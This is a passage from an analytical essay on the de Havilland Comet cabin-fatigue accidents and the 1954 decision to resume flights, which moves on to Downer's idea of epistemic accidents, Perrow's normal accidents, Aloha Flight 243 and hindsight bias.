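Around mid-1952, just after the Comet had entered service, engineers began to realize that static strength might not protect a pressure cabin from fatigue. De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, came across the problem while serving on a government committee on military aircraft. In October 1952 a draft requirement for military aircraft called for 10,000 loadings at a pressure above P. On 19 June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed 15,000 loadings for civil aircraft and warned that riveted joints and the frames of doors and windows might need to withstand 3P.

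The board chose 15,000 loadings to represent the flights in an aircraft's life. It added the extra pressure to allow for scatter, the variation in how many load cycles nominally identical structures survive. Two cabins built from the same drawings differ slightly in the thickness of the sheet and in the stresses around each rivet, and one may last several times as long as the other. A manufacturer that tests a single cabin can't tell whether it has picked a strong one or a weak one. If the cabin survives at a higher pressure than it will meet in service, there is more reason to think that a weaker one would survive at the normal pressure.

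De Havilland reacted within weeks. No Comet had yet flown more than 2,500 hours, or about 800 pressurized flights, and the company expected the cabin to last for 10,000 flights, or ten years. In July 1953 it began repeatedly loading the front section to P again. By September the section had survived about 16,000 of these cycles, on top of the 2,000 from the earlier tests. Then the skin cracked from a small defect at the corner of a window. Because the total of 18,000 cycles far exceeded the 10,000 flights expected, de Havilland concluded that the cabin was safe by an ample margin.

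The company ran more cycles than the board had proposed, but at a lower pressure. It loaded the section only to P, which left out the allowance for scatter. It was free to do so, since the board's paper was still a proposal. The company had also reused a specimen it had already loaded to 2P. Harper knew this might have lengthened the specimen's life. He decided the result was good enough anyway, because it amply covered the flights Comets had already made and would make in the immediate future.

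### The tank at Farnborough

The second Comet broke up near Naples in April 1954, only two weeks after the fleet had returned to service following the loss near Elba in January. On 18 April Sir Arnold Hall, the director of the RAE, decided to test a whole cabin under repeated loading. If the cabin had burst while filled with air, it would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the crack began. Hall's engineers instead put the cabin in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Because water hardly compresses, the cabin would split without exploding.

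The engineers used G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. For each simulated flight they raised the cabin to its working pressure once and bent the wings up and down to imitate gusts. Roughly every 1,000 flights they also raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch, as in a routine proof test. The cabin failed in June after 1,830 simulated flights, or 3,060 including its earlier real ones. The split started at the corner of an escape hatch window near the front. Algae in the test water had stained part of the crack, so it must have been open for several pressure cycles before it suddenly spread.

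The failure happened during one of the proof tests, but the court thought a few more ordinary cycles would have had much the same effect. P. B. Walker, who ran the RAE's structures department, estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank equalled about 2,500 in service, because the tank did not reproduce engine vibration or the jolts of takeoff and landing.

This showed that a Comet cabin could fail early, but it did not prove that the one lost near Elba had. In August the RAE received a piece of cabin roof that an Italian fishing boat had trawled up. It held two small windows for radio aerials, and metallurgists found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near the corner of one window. Paint and scratches on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had struck them while the wings were still attached. So the cabin had burst first, in more or less normal flight.

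Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, accepted that the cabin had burst but was not fully convinced that fatigue was the cause. If 3,000 flights was a typical life, it seemed improbable that two aircraft would both fail at about 1,000. According to the Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*, a news report of November 1954, the board's lawyer raised the same point with Walker, asking whether the tank test alone would have led him to expect a failure at 2,700 hours, about the age of the Naples aircraft. Tye could not name another cause that the RAE had missed, and agreed that fatigue became the most probable explanation once everything else had been ruled out. The court accepted fatigue as the cause at Elba on that basis. Almost none of the Naples aircraft was recovered, but the circumstances were so similar that the court attributed its loss to the same cause.

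### Why one cabin lasted 3,060 cycles and another 18,000

After the tank test, the RAE fixed strain gauges near the corners of the windows and estimated a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin under working pressure. Other loads in flight added about 2,700. De Havilland's own figure was 28,000. The assessors at the inquiry called a direct comparison misleading, because de Havilland's figure was an average over a few inches and the RAE's was the peak at a single point, so both could be correct. But cracks start where the stress is high, which made the average less useful for predicting fatigue. The assessors also concluded that the peak was far higher than de Havilland had suspected.

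De Havilland objected that if the stress at the edge was 43,000 at P, it would have been 86,000 at 2P. That is some 30% more than the alloy could bear, yet the test section had survived 2P. The assessors answered that the metal at the corners had stretched, which also explains why the fatigue test went so well.

Suppose the metal starts to stretch permanently at 60,000 pounds per square inch, a figure invented for illustration. At one and a third times P, the stress at the corner reaches about 57,000, so the metal does not stretch permanently. At 2P the stress would reach 86,000, but the corner stretches and the stress stops rising at 60,000. When the pressure comes off, the surrounding skin springs back to its old size and squeezes the stretched corner. The stress there falls by the full 86,000, leaving the corner 26,000 in compression. The next time the cabin reaches P, the stress rises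 by 43,000 and peaks at only 17,000, whereas in a new cabin it would peak at 43,000. This difference is invisible. Airlines received new cabins, and G-ALYU's had never been above one and a third times P.

The other part of the explanation is scatter, the variation in how many cycles similar structures survive. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, experience suggested that when the stress is high, the strongest of many similar structures will survive at least nine times as many cycles as the weakest. The failures at 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights fall within a range of just over 3 to 1, so Walker did not find them surprising.

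The same ratio can be applied to de Havilland's test. If the front section was as strong as the strongest Comet cabin, the weakest cabin would last 18,000 ÷ 9 = 2,000 flights. If it was in the middle of the range, with the weakest cabin lasting a third as long, the weakest would last 6,000. Both figures are above the 800 flights that Comets had made by July 1953 and below the 10,000 that de Havilland planned. The 18,000 cycles on one specimen could guarantee 10,000 flights for every aircraft only if the strongest cabin lasted no more than 1.8 times as long as the weakest. The test was good evidence that Comets could keep flying for the time being, which is all that Harper's argument required, but poor evidence that they could stay in service for ten years.

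This calculation uses later knowledge. The ratio comes from the 1955 report and applies to highly stressed metal, whereas de Havilland believed in 1953 that its cabin was lightly stressed. The calculation would not have prevented the accidents either. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights by January 1954 and, at the rate it was flying, would have reached 2,000 around the end of that year, so an engineer who had made the full allowance for scatter would still have let it take off. The Naples aircraft had made only 900 flights. Scatter of 9 to 1 can't explain the difference between 900 and 18,000, a ratio of 20, so the pre-loading has to account for much of the rest.

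A later test supports this. Atkinson and colleagues put another production Comet, G-ALYR, through pressure cycles in a tank and repaired cracks before they could destroy the aircraft. The first crack appeared at 5,248 cycles and was about to spread rapidly at 6,042.

| Cabin | Loading | Ever taken to 2P? | Cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet lost near Naples | Airline service | No | 900 |
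| Comet lost near Elba | Airline service | No | 1,290 |
| G-ALYU, RAE tank test | Service, then pressure and wing loads | No | 3,060 |
| G-ALYR, test by Atkinson and colleagues | Service, then pressure only | No | about 6,000 |
| De Havilland's front section | Pressure only | Yes | 18,000 |

The lifetimes of the four production aircraft differ by a factor of less than 7, and G-ALYR probably lasted as long as it did partly because its wings were not being bent. The cabin that had been pressurised to 2P lasted three times as long as the longest-lived of the four. With only one such cabin, nobody can say how much pre-loading, luck and the bulkhead each contributed to its life. The court called pre-loading "at any rate a partial explanation".

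The cracks in G-ALYR all started a short distance from the window's edge, at holes for the rivets that attached a reinforcing frame. The general stress at the outer row of rivets was only about 20,000 pounds per square inch, but a sharp-edged hole can triple the stress around it. Stress also varied around the windows, reaching 47,700 at the top rear corner of one but 35,500 at its bottom rear corner. De Havilland therefore had some reason to distrust calculations of the peak stress, but that was also a reason to measure it.

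### The court's verdict and its critics

The court found that the accident was not due to negligence or wrongful conduct by any party. It held that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice and could not be blamed for using few strain gauges, or for believing that a static test would guard against fatigue. Walker, who had no reason to flatter the company, also described the mistake as a general one, writing in the abstract of *Pressure-cabin Fatigue* (1956) that the fatigue life of cabins could be more critical "than had generally been supposed".

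The court judged other decisions by the same standard. While building the Elba aircraft, workers had found three cracks in the reinforcing plates around the aerial windows. They drilled a small hole at the ends of the cracks to stop them from spreading, and the chief inspector and the design department approved. This was normal practice where stresses were low. Here they were high, so the treatment was wrong, but the company's mistaken belief about stress had made this and a series of other later decisions look sensible. The court held that the company could not be blamed for not knowing that the treatment was wrong.

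This reasoning is persuasive for the years before 1952, with one reservation. The court accepted that de Havilland was "going outside the range of previous experience". The Comet's cabin worked at 8.25 pounds per square inch, compared with roughly 5.5 for other airliners of the time, so a belief that had worked well for them was still unproven for the Comet. De Havilland understood this, which is why it tested so much. But most of the extra testing was the same kind as before, at higher loads, so it relied on the same belief.

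Few people have disputed the verdict, and Bozovic's *Remembering the Comet* calls the report "unchallenged". But in 2002 a program on the British television station Channel 4 accused de Havilland of avoiding fatigue tests, citing secret letters. A former de Havilland employee who had appeared in the program called the accusation outrageous. In a reply posted on an aviation forum as *Comet Cover-up*, he asked who wrote the letters, when, and exactly what they said. The answers matter because the verdict depends on what the company knew. A letter warning it about the cabin would be very damaging, but a letter about the wing, which it was already testing for fatigue, would not.

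*The Comet Inquiry* (2025), an essay on a history blog, argues that the cabin was too light, that de Havilland should have known, and that the guilty escaped because the British establishment thought a jet airliner worth trying. Its most interesting evidence is the parties' agreed statement, heard by the court in its fifth week, that neither de Havilland's calculations nor Hall's contained errors and that the precise stresses were irrelevant to the inquiry. The essay suggests that everyone was agreeing not to sue. That is possible, but the essay offers no document to support this and gets basic facts wrong, including the cabin pressure. Despite the statement, the assessors went through the stress figures in detail.

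The most serious criticism comes from the FAA, which calls the reuse of the pre-loaded section "the significant misstep". The FAA also notes that the Comet arguably broke a British rule requiring the likelihood of disastrous fatigue failure to be extremely remote. That is correct, but it only shows how the aircraft turned out, since in 1952 everyone involved thought the Comet met the rule. The reuse of the section, however, was something de Havilland did when its chief structural engineer knew the objection to it.

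### Which choices were failures

All of these choices were organizational in the sense of the argument's second premise, and several helped cause the accidents. Much less of the record supports the conclusion that the organization failed. De Havilland exceeded the strength requirements, ran tests voluntarily, and started a fatigue test within weeks of the board's proposal.

BOAC is even harder to fault. It had maintained the aircraft according to the approved schedules, and more inspection would probably not have helped much. In tests by Atkinson and colleagues, about 90% of the structure's life had gone by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, and the researchers had stripped the paint and knew where to look. BOAC did put passengers on an immature aircraft. A former Comet pilot named Duffey told Flight Safety Australia that crews gradually became very conscious that "we were flying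 a development aircraft", with windscreens that misted over on fast descents and an autopilot that switched itself off without an audible warning. But these faults, which the crews could see, were unrelated to the cracking.

The regulator bears more of the responsibility than the verdict on de Havilland suggests. The Air Registration Board's governing body had 18 members, of whom four represented aircraft manufacturers, four operators and four insurers. Manufacturers also sat on the committee that helped the board write the rules, and their own inspectors did most of the inspecting, under the board's supervision. The court considered this system essentially satisfactory, but it meant that the board checked de Havilland's assumptions by relying on much the same body of opinion as de Havilland did. The board granted the Comet a full certificate in early 1952 without any fatigue test of the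 cabin, although fatigue tests were normal for wings by then.

By June 1953 the board knew enough to propose a better test, with an allowance for scatter, the variation in life between cabins. On 21 September it approved the renewal of the certificate for the Comet later lost near Naples, although no Comet cabin had passed the proposed test. Regulators seldom apply draft rules to aircraft already in service, and with 18,000 cycles on record the renewal must have looked easy. Even so, the board decided to let the aircraft keep flying soon after explaining in writing why one cabin's life is a poor guide to another's.

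Relevant knowledge was also scattered among organizations, much as Turner found in other disasters. The RAE was expert in fatigue but had worked only on the Comet's wing. In 1951 the Ministry of Supply, which controlled the RAE, had given up its right to approve the Comets going to BOAC. The court heard complaints that the industry made too little use of the RAE. It thought these might be exaggerated but recommended closer ties between the board and government researchers. In February 1955 a minister told Parliament that the government was acting on the court's recommendations (Hansard, 1955). The board decided to require tank tests of complete cabins, and from 1956 the rules specified a cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. The reform shows that such a requirement was possible, but hindsight bias makes it easy to conclude that the need for it was always obvious.

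The best candidate for an organizational failure is how de Havilland used its 1953 test. Harper's reason for accepting the result covered the immediate future, and the court found it reasonable given what people then knew. But according to the assessors, the company felt confident of a safe life well beyond ten years. Its evidence for this was a test of one incomplete cabin, at a pressure that left no allowance for scatter, after a pre-load that its own chief structural engineer suspected of lengthening the cabin's life. De Havilland could have kept the Comets flying and started a second test on a new cabin. Hall's engineers took less than ten weeks from the decision to test a cabin to its failure. They had the support of the whole RAE in a national emergency, so de Havilland would have needed longer. It had about four months between the end of its test and the accident at Elba.

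## The decision to resume Comet flights in March 1954

When the Comet entered service in 1952, its makers did not know they were wrong about fatigue in the cabin, which is a large part of why the court excused them. That excuse is harder to make for the decision to resume flights in March 1954, because by then everyone involved knew that a Comet had broken up in good weather and that they could not explain why.

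### The search for a cause

BOAC stopped its Comet passenger flights as soon as it heard that a Comet had crashed near Elba on 10 January, killing 35 people. Nobody had ordered it to, and the minister left the Comet's certificate of airworthiness in force. The next day a meeting at London Airport set up a committee under Charles Abell, the airline's deputy operations director for engineering, with members from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board. Its task, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, was to decide what modifications the Comet needed before BOAC could properly ask the minister to let passengers fly again, which is not quite the same as finding out what had destroyed the aircraft.

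The Abell Committee considered six possible causes: flutter (a dangerous kind of vibration) in a control surface, a gust that broke the structure, a malfunction in the hydraulic controls, structural fatigue, a failed cabin window, and an engine fire. When the members finished their work, they still thought fire was the most likely cause.

On their advice BOAC fitted steel armor around the engines' turbines in case a blade broke off, although nobody knew of a blade failing in this type of engine. Against fatigue they recommended one modification and two special inspections, all for the wing. Cracks had recently appeared in the first prototype's wing during a test at Farnborough, after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. Abell, like the Comet's designers, thought fatigue was much more likely in the wing than in the cabin.

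The committee had no such worry about the cabin's structure, because de Havilland's test section had survived 18,000 loadings in 1953. Harper and the company's chief designer, R. E. Bishop, still believed that this result removed any doubt about the cabin's fatigue life. Without the test, cabin fatigue would have been an open question, and the committee might well have tried to answer it, since it was willing to armor engines against a failure nobody had seen. The Air Registration Board had some reason to reopen the question because it had proposed a harsher test. However, even a full allowance for scatter would not have kept the Elba aircraft on the ground.

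Meanwhile BOAC stripped down its Comets. *Comets grounded for Examination* (1954), a newsreel, reported on 15 January that engineers were testing thousands of parts for signs of metal fatigue. By 20 January they had examined four Comets in detail and found nothing to explain the accident, according to Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament. The aircraft later lost near Naples also had special checks, and its cabin passed the routine proof test on 15 February. But a cabin can pass this test with very little of its fatigue life left, and the Elba aircraft had passed it in November 1953, two months before it broke up.

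### The advice to the minister

On 19 February BOAC's chairman sent the committee's results to Alan Lennox-Boyd, the Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation. He wrote that, if no further sign of the cause turned up in the meantime, BOAC would have taken every possible step before resuming flights. The minister consulted the Air Registration Board and the Air Safety Board, a panel of five people appointed by the minister, which had no legal powers.

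Lord Brabazon, the chairman of the Air Registration Board, acknowledged in a letter that nobody had established a definite reason for the accident. He wrote that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause", and that his board saw no reason to keep the modified aircraft on the ground once they had passed their flight tests. The published text dates the letter 4 April, after flights had resumed. That must be a mistake, probably for 4 March, because Lennox-Boyd told Parliament on 8 March that he had received both boards' advice.

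Sir Frederick Bowhill, the chairman of the Air Safety Board, gave similar advice on 5 March. His board also knew of no cause that would account for the accident, but it believed that engineers had done "everything humanly possible" and recommended normal operation without special restrictions. Another Comet had already broken up in a violent storm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people. An Indian court had blamed the storm, but Bowhill warned that his board could not rule out a different cause, "possibly common to both disasters".

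The two boards consulted, the Air Registration Board and the Air Safety Board, were not fully independent. Brabazon sat on both, and the Air Registration Board also had representatives on the Abell Committee, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The Air Safety Board did have expertise. Its members included Hall, who ordered the tank test six weeks later, but the court's report does not record what he personally advised in March.

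Lennox-Boyd announced on 8 March that flights would resume on the 23rd. In his statement, he congratulated the technical bodies on "the speed with which they have arrived at their recommendations" (Hansard, 1954). He did not mention that they had failed to find the cause. The next speaker, John Rankin MP, welcomed the decision and asked only whether it implied that BOAC should have grounded the fleet after an earlier accident.

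The Press' *Comet Flights Resume* (1954) reported that the first flight left for Johannesburg with 36 passengers, and Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale* adds that every seat was taken. On 8 April, 16 days after services resumed, a Comet that South African Airways was flying from Rome to Cairo crashed into the sea near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard. BOAC stopped its Comet flights again that night. The next day Lennox-Boyd reminded Parliament that he had given his "full concurrence" to the decision to resume, according to Hansard (1954). Within days he withdrew the certificates of all Comets.

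### Recognized and unrecognized ignorance

Before 1954, De Havilland's engineers believed they knew that the cabin would last, so they saw little reason to look further. In March 1954, the boards knew that something had destroyed a Comet, and they knew that they could not say what. An organization can take only general precautions, such as wide safety margins, against ignorance it doesn't recognize, but when it knows which question it can't answer, it can also wait, investigate, or expose fewer people to the danger in the meantime. A decision to go ahead is then easier to criticize, because the organization can't reply that it had no reason to hesitate.

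The boards did not know the cause, so they had engineers guard against every cause that anyone had thought of. This works only if the real cause is on the list, and a search that finds nothing makes that less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers are 90% sure the cause is on their list, and that if it is, inspecting the fleet has a 50% chance of finding traces of it. If they find nothing, the probability that the cause is something else rises from 10% to about 18%. Brabazon and Bowhill took the inspections and modifications as grounds for confidence. They were partly right, since the work removed some real dangers, but weeks of inspection without an explanation should also have made them doubt that the list included the real cause.

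The boards knew they had no explanation, but they also underestimated how much they did not know, because they trusted a test that seemed to rule out the actual cause, fatigue in the cabin. It is therefore fairer to criticize them for letting the Comet fly without an explanation than for missing fatigue, which few others suspected. Even after the Naples accident, the aviation writer Oliver Stewart (1954) argued in *Comet Questions* that none of the lost Comets had flown enough to make fatigue a likely cause. Hall ordered the tank test two days after the article appeared.

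### What waiting would have revealed and cost

When flights resumed on 23 March, the Royal Navy had raised only a small part of the Elba aircraft, including the engines, which reached the de Havilland Engine Company on 21 March. Its engineers took them apart and found no sign that any engine had failed before the aircraft broke up. The fire had damaged only the outside of the engines. Italian pathologists found that the victims had injuries from sudden decompression and burns that had probably occurred after death, which also suggested that the accident did not begin with a fire. It is not clear whether the Abell Committee knew of these findings.

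Waiting for the engines would thus have weakened the committee's leading theory without supplying a better one. The rest of the wreckage might have taken much longer to recover. The front of the cabin arrived at Farnborough on 15 April, a week after the Naples accident. The piece of roof with signs of fatigue came from a wider search that began only after the tank test had pointed to the cabin. In March, the authorities expected to recover far less wreckage than they eventually did. They might reasonably have feared that if they waited until they could explain the accident from the wreckage, the Comet would never fly again.

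A tank test would have been quicker. According to Smithsonian magazine, the cabin failed in the tank on 24 June, 67 days after Hall decided on the test. The same test, ordered on 11 January and carried out at the same speed, would have made the cabin fail around 19 March, four days before flights resumed. That result would probably have kept the Comets on the ground. The Press Association reported that Walker told the inquiry his colleagues at Farnborough would probably not have agreed to further flying. When the pilots' lawyer asked how long such a cabin could safely stay in service, Walker said he would not have thought it "worth flying at all".

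In practice the same test would probably have taken longer in January. Hansard (1954) records that the government made the investigation a "major national research project", backed by the full resources of the Ministry of Supply, only after the second accident. That accident also gave the investigators their best clues. Hall's team turned to cabin fatigue chiefly because two Comets had been lost in such similar circumstances, and because the modifications seemed to have eliminated many other causes. For example, Time's *Comet on the Bench* reports that British airmen were inclined to drop the theory that a flying turbine blade had blown up the fuel tanks, because the Naples aircraft had carried the new armor. But Hall also said that he had felt it necessary to study every possible cause in detail, and somebody could have done that in January, without a second accident.

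A longer wait would have kept passengers on slower aircraft. BOAC could apparently afford it. Its chairman reported a profit of £65,000 for the first quarter of the next financial year, when the Comets were grounded again (The Press, *Return of Comet Airliners*, 1954), though that figure covers the whole airline and does not show how much the grounding cost. De Havilland had more to lose. The United States had still not approved the Comet in October 1953, and an MP told Parliament that the manufacturers were "extremely worried" that they would be unable to go ahead with a contract (Hansard, 1953).

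There is less evidence that these interests influenced the decision. The forensic engineer Sean Brady writes that commercial and political pressure to resume was mounting, but cites no source. Politicians did want the Comet to succeed. Four days after the Naples accident, the opposition MP Ernest Davies insisted in Parliament that there must be no question of abandoning it, but by then the government had announced the resumption a month earlier. Nothing in the court's report shows anyone pressing Abell, Brabazon or Bowhill for a particular answer. The decision can also be explained without pressure, because the people who knew the Comet best trusted it. Ernest Rodley, one of its first airline pilots, later called it "a perfect airplane as far as we were concerned".

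### The court's verdict and common practice

In its report on the Naples aircraft, the court found that the minister had been properly advised about the resumption and that nobody was to blame. Both boards had recommended resumption, and only one Comet accident was unexplained. Engineers had taken steps against everything that the experts then considered dangerous. Neither Britain nor other countries normally grounded every aircraft of a type because of one unexplained accident. When the government accepted the court's recommendations in February 1955, none of the MPs who questioned the new minister asked about the decision to resume (Hansard, 1955).

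The boards' advice is a good defense of Lennox-Boyd, because he had to rely on experts, but it does not show that the experts were right to give it. The claim that only one accident lacked an explanation is also stronger than the advice. The court saw no sufficient reason to doubt that the storm had destroyed the Calcutta aircraft, but Bowhill had told the minister that the two accidents might share a cause.

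The practice the court described does seem to have existed. The Tudor IV airliner *Star Tiger* disappeared in 1948, and nobody could establish why. Other Tudor IVs were flying a year later, when a second one, *Star Ariel*, disappeared. The government then asked Brabazon to examine the design, according to Hansard (1949), and his interim findings gave no probable cause. Brabazon therefore knew from experience that a second loss could follow an unexplained one. BOAC had withdrawn its Stratocruiser airliners about a year before the Elba accident, according to The Spectator's *The Comet* (1954), but it suspected a particular engine fault.

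However, the practice concerned whether to ground a type of aircraft, which BOAC had already done, so it does not fit the decision of March 1954 very well. The boards had to decide whether engineers had learned or changed enough for passengers to fly again. Other airlines might never have stopped the flights, but that has little bearing on this question.

The practice also made more sense for established aircraft. When one aircraft is lost for no known reason from a type that has flown millions of hours, it is reasonable to guess that the cause was a freak event. The whole Comet fleet had flown less than 25,000 hours, or roughly 8,000 flights of about three hours. One unexplained break-up in 8,000 flights is a very rough measure of risk, but at that rate an airline making ten flights a day would lose an aircraft about every two years.

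Following common practice is good evidence that the individuals were not careless, since respected colleagues elsewhere would have done the same, but it does not show that the practice was reasonable. The practice itself can be the organizational failure, as it was at NASA before the *Challenger* launch. In 1954, British practice allowed a new type of airliner to return to full passenger service without an explanation of why it had crashed, as long as engineers had dealt with every cause they could think of.

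People could see the weakness of this at the time. The Spectator wrote five days after the Elba accident that any view of the cause would be "ill-founded speculation" until the wreckage had been salvaged and examined. On 23 March most of it was still on the seabed, and the engines had arrived only two days earlier, too recently for anyone to have studied them properly. It was reasonable to expect the authorities to examine at least the parts they already had before flights resumed. The committee already believed that fire was the most likely cause, so the case for waiting for the engines does not depend on hindsight, though the case for testing the cabin is easier to make with it.

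## Accidents that competent organizations could not have foreseen

When the Comet entered service in 1952, de Havilland's engineers had no accident to warn them, unlike the boards that let it fly again in March 1954. They and the people who checked their work thought they had good evidence that the cabin would last. A careful organization can test a machine by the best methods of its time and still miss a hidden fault. If the fault then causes an accident, the decision to operate the machine is also a cause, but any competent organization would have made the same decision. Calling the accident an organizational failure would blame people for not knowing about a fault that nobody knew about at the time.

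John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, has worked out this objection in the most detail. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because an engineering belief turns out to be false, although people had reasonable and logical grounds for it beforehand.

### Why a good test can mislead

Engineers test an airliner's safety in conditions that stand in for real flight. These conditions always differ from real flight in some way, so engineers have to judge which differences matter. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, points out that an unlimited number of things might affect the result, while engineers can control only some of them. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance.

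Aircraft engines, for example, have to survive flying into birds. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes how the FAA, the American aviation regulator, runs an engine at full power and fires dead birds into it from a cannon. It uses freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture. People still argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. Testers rely on a theory of which properties of a bird matter, both when they insist on fresh birds and when they ignore some other property.

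More tests could check those theories, but those tests would rest on further assumptions, so engineers eventually have to rely on an untested belief. If that belief is false and they used it to design both the machine and the test, the machine will pass. De Havilland, for instance, believed that a strong cabin would also resist fatigue, so it built a strong cabin and tested its strength.

The problem is worst for machines that must almost never fail. Regulators expect critical aircraft systems to run for an average of a billion hours between failures, and a single copy would have to run for more than 114,000 years to show this. Engineers test components for shorter periods and calculate the system's reliability from the results. If two components back each other up and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over a given time, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, but only if the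 failures are independent. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that gets a bird in one engine is more likely to get one in the other.

Downer's conclusion that epistemic accidents must exist seems right but modest. Any belief might be false, including those engineers use to build bridges, so the possibility of error doesn't tell us which accidents were unforeseeable, or how many. Downer himself says that some beliefs have much better support than others, and that epistemic accidents are a small part of a larger pool of accidents, many of which result from organizational errors.

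### Normal accidents and epistemic accidents

Downer developed his idea by comparing it with an older one from the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that certain systems will have accidents however well people run them. He called these normal accidents, meaning that they are inevitable, not that they are common. They are most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power plants. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. In a tightly coupled one, events follow each other so quickly and automatically that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because trouble in the sociology department won't immediately spread to physics. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple.

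Perrow's main example is Three Mile Island, where several faults occurred, none of them remarkable by itself. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cooling water. The backup valves were closed when they should have been open, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck, and its indicator light was misleading.

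Such accidents happen because ordinary faults can combine in so many ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has a billion possible dangerous combinations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring during the plant's life. If the combinations are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63%. An accident is therefore likely, but nobody could have predicted which combination would cause it, and the same one will probably never occur again.

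An epistemic accident doesn't need a coincidence. One false belief about one part is enough, and every machine that engineers built on that belief has the same fault. Downer derives several other differences from this:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Chance combination of small, familiar faults | A well-founded belief that is false |
| Can anyone foresee it? | No | No |
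| Where is it most likely? | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again in the same way? | Probably not | Probably, until engineers correct the belief |
| Does it overturn engineering theory? | Rarely | Yes |
| How much can engineers learn from it? | Little | A great deal |

Perrow put accidents that start with a single failed part in a separate class. He blamed them on institutions, which he thought could have prevented them with rigorous tests and inspections. Downer disagrees, because even a rigorous test can rest on a false belief.

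The link with innovation matters most for judging organizations, because engineers who use a new material can know that they are more likely than usual to hold a false belief about it, even if they can't know which belief is false. Recurrence matters too, because an organization that has had one unexplained accident has more reason to expect another than it would after a normal accident. The second Comet, for example, broke up for the same reason as the one before it.

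### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main example is a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. As it leveled off at 24,000 feet, an 18-foot section of the cabin roof tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft to her death, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots managed to land on Maui.

On early 737s, panels of the aluminum skin overlapped by about three inches, and Boeing relied mainly on glue to carry the load across the joint. The glue was difficult to apply. Where it failed to stick, salt water got in and corroded the metal, and the rivets had to carry the load instead. Small fatigue cracks then grew from many neighboring rivet holes. Cracks in a row like this can suddenly join into a long one.

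The National Transportation Safety Board's summary of the case, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance program to detect the failed glue and the fatigue damage. The board also criticized the airline's management for poor supervision and the FAA for not evaluating the maintenance program properly. It added that neither Boeing nor the FAA had provided a complete remedy after the early problems with the glue.

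The evidence against the airline is strong. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, Aloha gave its aircraft a heavy inspection every 15,000 flying hours, while Boeing recommended one every 20,000. But cabin fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights, and Aloha's flights were so short that its aircraft made about twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed. They therefore made about 50% more flights between heavy inspections than Boeing intended. Aloha also split the inspection into 52 packages and fitted some of the work into overnight checks.

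After the accident, inspectors found bulging skin, popped rivets or other damage along the joints of almost every 737 in Aloha's fleet. The safety board thought that pilots and mechanics had come to "accept the classic signs of on-going corrosion damage as a normal operating condition". Vaughan found something very similar at NASA.

Downer asks instead why the cracks were so dangerous. Boeing had divided the skin into 10-inch squares with reinforcing strips called tear straps. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, opening a small flap of skin that would release the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so it drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section, and the skin flapped open as planned. It also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights the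 aircraft was designed for, and found no major cracks. But that fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. Flight 243's aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, many of them in salty air.

On this reading, the accident resulted from a false belief about how cracks grow. The tests could not reveal the error because engineers had designed them around that belief. Mechanics could see the small cracks without knowing what they meant. Downer also notes that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, that Aloha insisted it had complied with every FAA requirement, and that few if any penalties followed.

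The FAA's account supports part of this. The belief in safe flapping was a reason for leaving the thin skin out of a special inspection program for older aircraft, and several tests and years of service had seemed to confirm it. But the same account makes it hard to call the whole accident unforeseeable. Airlines had reported corrosion in the joints since 1970. Boeing changed the design in 1972 and in 1974 told airlines to inspect the old joints for fatigue cracks. In 1987, after airlines had found such cracks, Boeing issued an alert covering several seams. The FAA made inspections compulsory for only one pair of those seams, and the roof failed at one of the others.

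Following these instructions did not require knowing that small cracks could join up. An airline that found and repaired the cracks would have prevented the accident even if everyone still trusted the tear straps. There was also less reason to trust them. From 1974 there were reports that the straps were coming unglued from the skin, and a loose strap can't be relied on to stop a crack. In 1981 another 737 broke up over Taiwan because of extensive corrosion in the lower fuselage.

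So Aloha involved both an honest error of engineering knowledge and an organizational failure. The false belief helps explain why the roof came off instead of a small flap opening, and the poor maintenance explains why the cracks were still there. Downer says he uses the accident to illustrate the idea, not to prove it.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

A passenger on Flight 243 said afterwards that she had seen a crack near the door as she boarded, but she had not mentioned it to the crew. Once we know that the roof came off, it is hard to imagine seeing the crack and still taking a seat. This is an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known.

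*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes three experiments that measured this effect. In the first, Israeli students read a description of roughly 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups were each also told that a different outcome had really happened, so three of the four were given a false ending.

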